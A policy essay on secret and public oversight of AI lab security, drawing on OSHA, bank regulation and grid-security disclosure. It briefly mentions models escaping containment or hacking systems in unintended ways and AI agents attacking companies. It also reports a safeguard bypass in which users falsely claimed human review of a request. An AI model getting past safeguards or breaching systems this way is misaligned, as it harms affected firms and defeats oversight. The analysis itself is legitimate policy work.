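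The June order also created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure help the government find and repair software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on 14 July but did not disclose which companies are involved, on what terms they take part, or the clearinghouse's legal basis. GOLD EAGLE depends on the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and a senior official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed.

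### A framework that selected firms have read

The administration finished the voluntary review framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models were classified but the framework itself was not. Protect Democracy reads the June order as providing for the classification of only the benchmarking method. Its filing quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed White House official accepted that the document was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

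Officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Outsiders know about its contents from people briefed on such meetings. They say it covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but not open-source models, and that it doesn't clearly define "closed-source" or "advanced". Officials from several parts of the administration would review a model for thirty days, during which the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log whoever used it.

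If that account is right, the framework contains lab security commitments. A developer that let staff copy the model during those thirty days, or kept no log, would be breaking a promise to the government about protecting its models. But campaigners and journalists have not read these commitments, so they cannot hold the developer to them.

In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that the government has a basic responsibility to share the parameters of its reviews. They also raised a concern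 about competition. As The Next Web explains, a company that has read the rules can design its model and schedule around them, while smaller and open-source developers, whom the White House generally left out of its briefings, have to guess.

### The government's reasons for withholding it

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's complaint is that the executive branch is deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

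The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary on a small news site, describes both. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and released none of them, even in part. They fall into three groups:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for national security, for material that another statute protects, and for privileged communications within government.
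- A draft of an executive order on AI security, also seven pages and dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites for the framework's legal authority. It claims privilege.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI labs, identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

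The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials indicated in August. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, according to the Department of Justice's guide. So either somebody classified all or part of the framework after the White House described it as unclassified, or that description was wrong. Late classification can be lawful, but it would be awkward for the companies that read the document in August, because some of their staff may have had no clearance. The letter's phrase "grave damage to national security" matches neither the classification order's wording for Secret nor its wording for Top Secret.

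The government bases the statutory exemption on the 2015 information-sharing Act. That Act protects information that companies volunteer, so the argument seems stronger for customer lists than for rules the government wrote itself. When Bot Mutiny reported in early November, it had found no court ruling on any of these grounds, and the framework was still unpublished.

### The September accord

The White House took the opposite approach to its next agreement and published the text. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four commitments:

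- Internal controls will monitor models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

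All four concern how models behave. They address the summer's containment failures, but not a spy in a conference room or the theft of a model. A lab could honour the whole accord and still neglect the defences that matter most against a foreign intelligence service.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes a faint threat of binding rules. It says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The reports go to each company's board, and the published commitments don't require the companies to make them public. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on the companies to say whether they have kept their promises.

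On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates, which Channel NewsAsia lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Journalists can check whether the companies meet these dates. Asking whether a company named an auditor by 31 December, for example, reveals nothing to an intruder.

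### Reporting incidents to the government

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI and must report to him by the start of February 2027. Its head, Clayton, told an interviewer that one of its central priorities was how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond, and that it was considering making reports mandatory. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said. At its first meeting, in late October, the task force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability.

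The task force's membership could discourage labs from reporting fully. Clayton wants dialogue with the companies to be "candid and comprehensive", but one of his vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading AI companies and is expected to demand testimony and documents from them. The task force is also studying how existing liability law could apply to AI firms. A lab deciding how much to volunteer would want to know whether its report could be used in the FTC's investigation. The 2015 Act's use restriction addresses this concern for threat indicators, but a new reporting system would need its own protection.

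Having an intelligence chief in charge also has advantages. Clayton's agencies may already know about a foreign operation that a lab has only partly detected, and they could match the lab's report to their own intelligence. But a report could become harder to release once an analyst has combined it with classified material.

Crowell & Moring describes a wave of state laws requiring transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. A duty to report to a state agency does not make the report public. Legislators still have to decide whether outsiders may request it, whether the agency may share it with federal officials, and whether the agency must publish totals. Totals would be useful even if every report stayed confidential. If an agency announced that it had received fourteen reports in a year and newspapers had covered three, the public would have its first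 measure of how many incidents it normally doesn't hear about, though that measure would exclude any that the labs had missed or failed to report.

### Secret facts and secret rules

The arguments for keeping a fact about a lab secret differ from those for keeping a rule secret, and so do the consequences. The fact might be that a particular lab has no second approval on its build system, while the rule might be that labs under review must restrict and log access to their models.

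Secrecy about facts is easiest to defend when it is temporary. If OpenAI had announced the discovery of the recorder at once, the suspect might have fled or destroyed evidence. Once a lab has fixed a weakness, describing it is much less dangerous, unless the description would expose the source. For example, SecureWorld reports that Anthropic's model testing with CAISI showed that users could get past a model's safeguards by, among other things, falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request. Anthropic fixed the weakness, and trade journals now write about it freely.

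The case against keeping facts secret is that the lab and the agency can both put off dealing with them, and people who depend on the lab lose the chance to protect themselves. When AI agents attack another company, that company needs to know quickly, whatever the public is told.

Repairing a system does not make the rules safer to publish, because the system may face the same test next year. The Next Web, which otherwise favours publication, points out that a sophisticated adversary could learn from a published review framework what officials check and what they ignore. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could also aim just below it to avoid the thirty-day wait. A spy could learn from the names of trusted partners which organisations hold an unreleased model, and some of those may be easier to break into than the lab.

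These arguments support hiding thresholds, test contents and perhaps names, but little else. The June order already discloses that there will be a review, which may last thirty days. Officials could also disclose who conducts it, what security duties the developer accepts and what happens if the developer breaks them, without helping an attacker much. The signatories of the September letter asked for parameters of this kind.

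Keeping rules secret also causes harm that keeping facts secret does not. A firm cannot comply with requirements it has not seen, so companies that have seen them gain an advantage over the rest. State legislators must write standards without knowing what the federal government already requires, a harm Protect Democracy describes in its filing. Officials who apply unpublished rules can also treat two firms differently without anyone noticing. Allen accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Even readers who doubt that accusation might want someone to be able to check whether officials apply the rules equally.

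The most serious effect of a secret rule on enforcement is that it makes publicity less effective even when the facts are known. Suppose a newspaper accurately reported that forty employees at a frontier lab had used an unreleased model during its government review. Publishing the story might be legal, but readers could not tell whether the lab had broken its commitment, because the secret framework might have allowed forty employees, or four, or none.

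## What public exposure does to firms and regulators

When a regulator publishes a firm's failure, the firm may lose customers, staff or investors. Other firms learn that the same could happen to them. The public also finds out whether the regulator acted, and can judge it accordingly. Secrecy weakens all three effects. Each works through different people, so a government trying to replace them needs to know how each one works.

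A firm named publicly can lose business. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer. Starbucks stopped doing business with it a week after the American workplace safety agency described its safety violations in a press release. A former head of the agency said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about being named in a press release than about being fined. He had promoted the press releases as "regulation by shaming", so his account needs some independent support.

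### The press release threshold

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices in May 2009 to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications, named the employer, and described what the inspector had found.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares workplaces with penalties just above and just below OSHA's threshold for naming them. OSHA named only the worst workplaces, so comparing them with all the others would be misleading. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is far more likely to appear in the local paper. Because the fines are nearly equal, a difference in what happens next should come from the publicity. OSHA did not disclose the threshold, so employers had little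 chance to bargain their penalties down to just below it, and Johnson found no suspicious cluster of penalties there.

Johnson then looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. According to his online appendix, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the threshold than near those just below it. OSHA followed its own rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 percent from the average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a fall of only about half a violation.

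The effect shrank to 0.84 fewer violations within ten kilometres and 0.66 within fifty. It seems to have lasted up to three years, though most of the estimates for shorter periods are imprecise. Serious accidents also became less common at nearby workplaces, so employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, because an inspection mainly improves the inspected workplace, while a press release reaches a whole district. Johnson told Safety+Health, in its article *"Regulation by Shaming"*, that about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry follow within 31 miles of a press release. The 210 figure depends heavily on assumptions like this one. An earlier draft of the paper, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gave a conservative figure of 40 or more, although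 it estimated the same 73 percent effect on nearby workplaces.

The evidence about the named workplaces is weaker. Inspectors found fewer violations when they returned, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident. The study is therefore mainly evidence that publicity warns other firms.

Johnson concludes that those firms improved safety to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the bad news to demand better conditions or higher pay. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations within ten kilometres where local unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. There is less support for the explanation that managers learned from the release what inspectors were looking for, because violations of the rules it named fell by 0.22 per inspection, the same amount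 as violations of all other rules.

Publicity also helps the agency find violations. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used the same threshold to study more than a million tips to OSHA. After a press release, tips about nearby firms in the same industry rose by about 15 percent for six months and then returned to normal. The 554 press releases brought in roughly 400 extra tips, which led to about 172 extra inspections. The increase was concentrated after releases that told workers how to report a problem. Tips did not rise significantly when no news outlet covered the release.

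Heese and Leonelli also found that OSHA detected 21 percent more violations. This and Johnson's finding can both be true because they counted all the violations OSHA found in an area, including those from the extra inspections, while he counted violations per inspection. Firms can become safer on average while OSHA gets better at finding the ones that haven't.

### When bank orders became public

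The effect on regulators is harder to study, because researchers need to know what officials did out of public view. American banking offers a rare chance to find out. Regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices, for example by raising more capital. They began issuing these orders in 1966, generally without telling the public. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing them, but only 57 of 768 comment letters were in favour. Banks warned that frightened depositors would withdraw their money. Congress required publication anyway in August 1989, in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act.

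Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared the orders regulators issued before and after that law. They found many of the secret orders because the law required regulators to publish a notice when they lifted an old order after 1989, and the notice gave the bank's name and the date of the original order. An early version of the study, their *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), explains that this method misses any order both issued and lifted before the law. Because orders usually take two to four years to resolve, the early version went back only four years. Any orders still missing would make it look as if regulators issued fewer orders in the secret period than they did, and so exaggerate the change.

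After the law, regulators issued more orders and did so sooner. They also relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see, such as a bank's published figures for loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. According to Chicago Booth's summary of a 2020 draft, a bank with many such loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (at the 25th) before the law, and 1.75 times as likely after it. The orders also grew 46 percent longer, became harder to read and contained more boilerplate.

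Not all of these changes suggest better supervision. Officials who expect outsiders to check their work have a reason to act before a bank collapses, and in the 2019 draft, failing banks were less likely to have received an order while orders were secret. But officials also have a reason to prefer cases they can defend with public figures. Kleymenova and Tomy say that regulators may collect less private information when their actions are visible, which would be a serious loss in a field where the worst problems are hidden. The boilerplate suggests that regulators were writing partly to protect themselves.

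Depositors withdrew money, as the banks had feared. According to the 2019 draft, uninsured deposits, which the owner can lose if the bank fails, fell by about 25 percent at banks with a published order, compared with similar banks that had none. Local newspapers covered only about one order in ten, and withdrawals were larger when they did.

Banks with public orders improved their capital and loan quality, yet they failed sooner than banks with secret orders, by almost nine months in the 2020 draft. Some of those banks may have been beyond saving, in which case closing them early limited the damage. Others might have recovered if their depositors had stayed.

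### The savings-and-loan crisis

Publicity may not explain everything that followed the 1989 law, because Congress passed it during a crisis. Large numbers of savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, had failed during the 1980s, and the cost had drained public insurance funds. Regulators had just been blamed for the crisis and might have become stricter even if their orders had stayed secret. More banks were in trouble, which alone would produce more orders. The same law also raised the penalties regulators could impose.

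Kleymenova and Tomy tested for this in several ways. In the 2019 draft, they dropped the years immediately after the law and compared the secret period with 1994 to 1998, when the crisis had passed. The results were similar. The published study also allows for competition from savings institutions and reaches the same conclusions.

The most persuasive test uses local newspapers. After the law, regulators in counties with higher news circulation became 40 percent more likely to issue an order and acted 31 percent faster, according to Chicago Booth. A national crisis or a higher maximum fine would not obviously have a larger effect where more people read a newspaper. These counties could differ in other ways, so the test does not show how much of the increase came from publicity, but it is strong evidence that publicity had some effect on regulators.

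Secrecy affects the regulator's behavior as well as the firm's, as the capture model in Ayres and Braithwaite can illustrate. When the damage to the agency's mission, H, equals the firm's gain, the regulator stops punishing cheating once the weight it gives the firm's interests, α, reaches 0.5. Suppose officials would also suffer public embarrassment worth a fifth of H if people saw them overlook the cheating. The regulator then keeps punishing until α reaches 0.6. Making the file secret removes that embarrassment, so the limit returns to 0.5 and the firm needs less influence to escape punishment.

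Officials who supervise frontier labs in secret would have one advantage over the bank regulators, because they could act on what their examiners had seen without needing a public statistic to justify the action. But nobody outside would know if they chose not to act.

### What a private penalty would have to cost

A simple model shows how much pressure the firm itself loses. Suppose fixing a fault costs a lab C. If the lab leaves the fault alone, there is a chance p that somebody detects it. The lab then pays a formal penalty F, suffers a reputational loss R, and bears any private sanction S, such as a lost government contract. A lab that cares only about money fixes the fault when

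p(F + R + S) > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that the repair costs $20 million and the chance of detection is 0.3. The promise was voluntary, so F is zero, and there is no private sanction yet. If exposure would cost the lab $200 million in lost business, its expected loss is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million. This is three times the cost of the repair, so the lab makes the repair.

If the failure must stay secret, R falls to zero and the lab has no financial reason to act. A private sanction S restores that reason if 0.3 × S > $20 million, so S must be more than about $67 million. S can be much smaller than the $200 million reputational loss it replaces, because that loss was more than enough to persuade the lab.

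This assumes that secrecy leaves the chance of detection unchanged, which is optimistic. Heese and Leonelli's results suggest that publicity brings in tips, so a secret system may detect less. The required sanction rises quickly as detection falls:

| Chance of detection | Private sanction needed to justify a $20 million repair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than $200 million |
| 0.2 | More than $100 million |
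| 0.3 | More than $67 million |
| 0.6 | More than $33 million |
| 0.9 | More than $22 million |

An agency that can't impose large private sanctions could therefore inspect more often instead. Doubling the chance of detection halves the sanction it needs.

In the model, detection is also a single event that ends in punishment. Under responsive regulation, the first detection leads to a conversation, and the lab can avoid any sanction by fixing the fault then. A calculating lab would therefore wait until somebody found the fault. The threat of a sanction matters after that warning, when the agency knows what to check and the chance of detecting further delay is close to 1. A sanction of little more than $20 million would then be enough to make the lab act. This helps an agency with weak powers, but the lab would be exposed to spies until the first inspection.

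The model also omits the lab's own losses from espionage. If a fault carries a 5 percent chance of a theft that would cost the lab $100 million, fixing it is worth $5 million to the lab even without a regulator. The private sanction then has to supply only the other $15 million of incentive, so the required sanction drops from $67 million to $50 million. The model leaves out the harm that a theft does to everyone else, which is the government's main reason for intervening.

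The model also leaves out the conscientious managers Braithwaite described, who keep promises because they think they should. A lab whose security chief believes the second approval is necessary may install it even if p is zero. Finally, the model assumes the lab knows about the fault, and that whoever decides whether to spend the money would bear the loss. Neither is certain in a large company, where a manager may have changed jobs before anyone discovers the fault.

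### When shaming fails or backfires

Bad publicity puts little pressure on a firm if the people who hear about it cannot do much in response. OSHA's press releases had no measurable effect on nearby workplaces where unions were weak. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make such releases less effective in the future.

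A firm that fears exposure may also try to hide the fault. In the example above, the lab repairs the fault if the chance of detection is above 0.1. If it can lower that chance below 0.1 by discouraging internal reports or keeping audits vague, even a $200 million loss of reputation is not enough to make it do the repair. The threat of publicity would then leave the fault in place and make it harder to find. Kleymenova and Tomy mention a similar worry that banks expecting disclosure may cooperate less with their examiners.

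The punishment can also be out of proportion to the offence. A regulator sets the size of a fine but cannot control how many depositors leave after a disclosure. The banks that improved their finances and failed anyway may be examples. For a lab, the harm could come from intruders attracted by news of its weak defences.

Some people object to shaming even when it works. An article from the Cato Institute calls OSHA's press releases unlawful and immoral, and says the agency embellished its accusations. An employer can contest an OSHA citation, but by the time it wins, the newspaper story may be months old. The problem would be worse for a lab accused on the basis of classified intelligence, because it might be unable to publish its defence.

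### From guardrails and bank loans to espionage

OSHA's press releases publicised violations that inspectors had found, whether or not anyone had been hurt, whereas publicity about AI labs has mostly followed incidents. Johnson's results suggest that an official announcement can make a firm face consequences for a missing safeguard before it leads to a disaster.

However, the workers who imposed that cost could themselves be injured by a missing guardrail. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model, much of the harm falls on people with no direct dealings with the lab. Customers may care little about model weights, even if they care a great deal about their own data. Skilled researchers have some bargaining power and might object to having their work stolen, but neither study measures that kind of response. The reputational loss from poor security against spies could therefore be much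 smaller than the $200 million in the example. If so, publicity would put less pressure on labs, and less would be lost by keeping failures secret than it first appears.

The figure of 210 inspections does not apply to AI labs, because it adds up small improvements across many workplaces. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September, and not all of them are frontier labs.

The banking evidence about regulators probably carries over better to AI labs. Bank supervisors, like the officials who work with labs, deal repeatedly with firms whose confidential records they can see and the public cannot. Their tendency to act sooner when people are watching doesn't depend on anything specific to bank loans. Bank regulators, however, issued formal orders, which left records that researchers could eventually find. An official who relies on a lab's voluntary promise may never issue a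 formal decision, and then researchers would have nothing to count even after the secrecy ended.

After a security failure at one lab, an agency might not need publicity to warn the others, because there are so few. It could tell their cleared security chiefs as much as classification rules allowed. But nearby employers responded to OSHA's press releases only where workers could make violations expensive, which suggests that hearing about another firm's trouble was not enough to change their behavior. If the first lab suffered no penalty, the others would mostly learn from a private warning that they could break their commitments without being punished.

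## Publishing the verdict but not the details

Under partial disclosure, an agency tells the public that a failure or sanction occurred, or how serious it was, but keeps the technical details secret. The agency might release a name, a grade, the size of a penalty or a total for the whole industry. It might also publish a full account once the firm has fixed the weakness. If partial disclosure were enough to worry a firm's customers, staff and directors, publicity would still put some pressure on the firm. American electricity regulators proposed a scheme of this kind for grid security in 2019, but a year later they decided to publish less than they had before.

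### The electricity regulators' reversal

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the American bulk power system and relies on an industry-sponsored body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to enforce reliability standards, including those for cyber and physical security. When NERC penalises a power company, it files a notice of penalty, which FERC can review. From 2010, NERC published the security notices with the companies' names and the most sensitive details removed. Michael Mabee, a campaigner on grid security, counted 253 such cases involving close to 1,500 companies by July 2019, according to a press release on michaelmabee.info (2019).

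This practice came under pressure in 2018, when people began requesting the names under the Freedom of Information Act. FERC's staff released a few names when they judged that disclosure would not endanger the grid. In January 2019, NERC filed a notice against an unnamed utility that had agreed to pay a $10 million penalty, the largest on record for cybersecurity, for 127 violations. Several news outlets identified the company as Duke Energy, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted this when it asked FERC to confirm the name.

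In August 2019, FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* proposed that each notice have a public cover letter giving the violator's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty. All details of the violation, the repair and any remaining vulnerability would go into a non-public attachment (FERC, 2019). Staff had been redacting notices line by line and could easily miss something, so they hoped that separating the two would also prevent mistakes. Cheryl LaFleur, then a FERC commissioner, welcomed the review and wrote in *Statement of Commissioner LaFleur* (2019) that state regulators and the public had "a legitimate interest in such violations".

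The proposal drew 77 sets of comments. In a second paper, published on 23 September 2020, staff of the two bodies concluded that the first plan was "insufficient to protect the security of the bulk power system" (S&P Global, 2020). NERC would now ask FERC to treat all of each security filing as protected infrastructure information, and FERC's staff would agree. NERC would also stop posting the redacted versions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). The campaigners, who had asked for names, would therefore lose the anonymous accounts that they and other power companies had been able to read for ten years.

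### How harmless facts combine

The case for withholding everything rests on aggregation, the idea that individually harmless facts can help an attacker who combines them. FERC accepted a version of this argument in 2006, when it wrote that merely identifying a company with a vulnerable system could lead attackers to focus on that company. The Department of Energy (2019) made the argument most fully in the 2019 debate, opposing the publication of names although it supported much of the rest of the plan.

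If a cover letter names a utility, an attacker can look up the utility's executives and send them deceptive emails, or scan its systems for openings. The penalty suggests how serious the failure was, and public maps show which facilities the utility runs, so the attacker can estimate where an intrusion would do the most damage. Several letters about the same company over a few years mark it as a persistently weak target. If letters name several companies in one region, an attacker might plan to attack them together.

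Naming the standard narrows the search further. The ISO-RTO Council, which represents the organisations that run regional electricity grids, gave the example of a utility that repeatedly violates the standard on configuration changes. The Council explained that an intruder would learn from this that the utility has trouble preventing and detecting unauthorised changes to its computer systems. The broken promise about the build system is a failure of the same kind.

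The Council did suggest publishing a cover letter with the company's name, the number of violations, the number of standards involved and the penalty, but not which standards. Investors and state officials could then compare a company with its peers. The Council would have published a name only after the company had exhausted its appeals. It also wanted to let companies ask for anonymity if they could show a specific security danger, and it accepted that "mere reputational damage" would not be enough.

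The Department of Energy proposed that FERC instead publish the total number of violations of each standard in each of NERC's six regions every quarter. The public could then compare regions and see whether violations of a particular standard were becoming less common. But the department had also warned that publishing several companies' violations of the standard on network perimeters could reveal that a whole region managed its firewalls badly. A quarterly count by standard and region could reveal the same thing, even without the companies' names. Attackers would still have to work out which companies were responsible, but they could easily look up the region's utilities.

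### The consumer advocates' answer

Consumer advocates mostly accepted that some details should stay secret, but they objected to letting companies assert a danger without demonstrating it. The New Hampshire Office of the Consumer Advocate (2019), which represents the state's household electricity customers, asked FERC to presume that information should be public and to make NERC justify any redaction case by case. Because utilities had told the office that potential intruders probed their systems repeatedly every day, it doubted that a name and a short description would tell sophisticated attackers anything new.

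The office also thought the first white paper offered too little. Each security standard contains many separate requirements, so naming only the standard says little about what went wrong. It backed a counter-proposal from Mabee to publish seven items:

- every field in NERC's existing spreadsheet of penalties, plus the violator's name
- the date on which somebody discovered the violation
- how long it lasted
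- how it came to light
- a description in plain English
- the factors that raised or lowered the penalty
- any settlement agreement

Some of these would help the public judge the regulator as well as the company. If companies had reported most violations themselves, for example, readers could ask whether NERC's inspectors were finding much. Public Citizen had a particular reason to want such a check, because NERC had asked FERC to keep its filings confidential and, according to Public Citizen (2019), ten of the twelve members of NERC's board came from the utility sector.

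Neither side had much evidence about attacks. The Department of Energy described what an attacker could do with a name, but did not cite an attack that had followed a disclosure. The most direct evidence came from Tyson Slocum, who directs Public Citizen's energy programme. He told Utility Dive that there had been no reported surge in attacks on Duke or another large utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, after news reports in 2019 identified them as companies fined for security violations. Two companies are a small sample, and a surge might not have been reported. Public Citizen's own comments quote a FERC official who said that utilities seldom report successful attacks even when promised confidentiality.

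The evidence that naming violators improves compliance was equally thin in this debate. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP 2019) appealed to "logic and practice". Johnson's study of OSHA press releases would have been more useful, since it found that publicity about one workplace reduced violations at others nearby. But publicity might put a vulnerable computer network at greater risk, which it doesn't do to an unsafe workplace.

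Three trade associations also warned that if FERC released names, power companies "may re-evaluate whether they will continue to self-report". Public Citizen read this as a threat to break the law, because companies must report their violations. The ISO-RTO Council argued more persuasively that companies often report borderline cases out of caution, including some that may not be violations, and might stop reporting them if they expected to be named in the press. The Council wanted FERC to leave such minor matters out of any public notice.

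A voluntary partnership with AI labs would be more exposed to this problem than NERC is, because a lab that stopped reporting might not be breaking any law. Officials could reduce the risk by promising not to publish any fault that a lab itself reports and repairs by an agreed date. Naming a lab publicly would then be a step on the enforcement pyramid, taken only after a private warning and a missed deadline, so a cooperative lab would have little to fear from reporting a fault.

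### Whether fines made publicity unnecessary

FERC had another reason for thinking it could do without publicity. Its spokesperson told Utility Dive that the law relies mainly on "the prospect of substantial penalties – not public scrutiny" to make companies comply. That describes how the law is meant to work, but it doesn't show that fines were large enough to deter anyone. Nobody in the debate compared compliance with and without publicity.

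The record penalty, $10 million for 127 violations, averages about $79,000 per violation. In June 2019, Public Citizen intervened in two smaller cases, in which unnamed utilities had each been fined $1 million for violations that posed "a serious or substantial risk" to the grid.

Secrecy may also weaken the fines. American utilities recover many of their costs through prices that state regulators approve. Slocum said customers pay for almost all cybersecurity investment this way, and Public Citizen worried that they would end up paying for violations too. A state regulator that does not know which company NERC has fined would find it harder to ensure shareholders pay. If customers pay instead, the fine costs the company little and gives its managers less reason to change anything. Naming the company therefore makes the fine more effective, and is also a penalty in itself.

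Even if FERC was right about electricity, its reasoning cannot support secrecy in a voluntary partnership, because such a partnership has no fines. Even a fine as large as NERC's record would add an expected loss of only $3 million for the lab in the earlier model, which has a 0.3 chance of being caught, while the repair would cost it $20 million.

Partial disclosure does not have to preserve all the force of publicity. Full exposure cost the lab $200 million in that example. If officials publish less, some fraction f of that loss survives, and the lab makes the repair when

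0.3 × f × $200 million > $20 million,

which means that f must be greater than one third. Publishing only a name and a poor grade could be enough if customers and staff reacted at least a third as strongly as they would to the whole story. The result depends on how much they care. If full exposure would cost the lab only $50 million, the expected loss is $15 million, and even complete publicity would not pay for the repair.

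### What the electricity industry still publishes

The 2020 decision applied to security standards, and regulators still name companies that break other rules. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* reports a $175,000 settlement with Georgia Power. Much more detail is public about a 2025 penalty against Cooperative Energy. According to Certrec's *Cooperative Energy Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6; Received $20,000 Penalty*, a summary by a compliance firm, the cooperative had used the wrong factor to calculate the safe capacity of some equipment, partly because of inadequate training. It had to lower a power line's rating from 273 to 223 megavolt-amperes. Because the name and details are public, other companies can check their own calculations for the same mistake, and Cooperative Energy's customers can learn of it.

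For security violations, the public gets totals and general lessons. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five security standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance in 2025, while the most frequently violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89. These figures show which rules companies find hardest to follow, but not whether companies are less careful about security, because a standard that covers thousands of devices creates more chances for error and conscientious self-reporting also raises the count.

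FERC's staff conduct their own confidential security audits and publish the combined lessons. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* summarises the October 2025 report, which found that most of the companies' protections met the standards but that some possible violations and security risks remained. Security managers can use a report like this to look for the same faults, but it puts no pressure on the companies where auditors found them, because outsiders can't tell which companies those were.

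The ISO-RTO Council had feared, among other things, that companies would lose the chance to learn from one another's violations. Other companies could learn from the old redacted notices what had gone wrong, how the violator had fixed it and what penalty NERC had thought appropriate. The Council suggested a password-protected database of anonymised notices that only power companies could read. A similar database could warn a group of AI labs about common faults without revealing anything to the public, though the labs would probably recognise which of them each notice described.

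### Waiting until the repair is finished

Delaying publication addresses the most obvious danger, that a published account will lead intruders to an open weakness. Under the first white paper, NERC would have filed each notice only after the company had finished its repairs. According to the campaign site Secure the Grid, Mabee objected that a company could then drag out the repairs for years to keep its name out of the news.

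The lab in the model shows why this is plausible. Suppose officials will publish a full account once the lab repairs its fault, and publication will cost the lab $200 million. Suppose also that the lab values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today. Delaying the repair for a year then saves it about $20 million in exposure costs and another $2 million on the repair itself. A lab that cared only about money would therefore have a reason to keep delaying.

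Officials could remove most of this incentive by counting the time until publication from when they find the fault rather than from when the lab repairs it. They might promise to publish after twelve months unless officials decide that the weakness is still too dangerous to describe. The lab could still try to exploit that exception by leaving the weakness open. Mabee's list partly addresses this because it includes how long each violation lasted. A lab that took three years over a three-month repair would eventually have to explain the delay as well as the fault.

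Some officials think the danger continues after the repair. The Department of Energy's argument about persistently weak companies applies to old violations too, since a company that neglected its defences in the past may be neglecting others now. Mabee sued FERC over this question in 2019. His reply brief of September 2022 (michaelmabee.info, 2022) addresses whether FERC may withhold the names of companies that repaired the faults long ago. The most recent violation at issue dated from July 2019. In January 2025, Mabee was still submitting evidence and the court had not yet ruled (*Plaintiff's Notice of Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, 2025).

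A rule that permits disclosure after the danger has passed is therefore of little use if officials can dispute whether it has passed. An agreement with AI labs could avoid part of this problem by setting in advance what will be disclosed and when. It would also need to address commercial secrecy. In June 2019 the Supreme Court broadened the exemption for confidential business information. The exemption now covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government on a promise of privacy, and the Department of Energy urged power companies to mark such information in their submissions. A lab could use the same exemption to resist a request for its security file even after fixing every weakness the file describes.

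### Anonymity among six firms

Publishing totals or unnamed cases protects a company only if it could be one of many. Even in the electricity industry, where the anonymous cases involved nearly 1,500 companies, reporters identified the one that paid the record fine. About six companies build the most capable AI models in the United States, and journalists already cover each closely.

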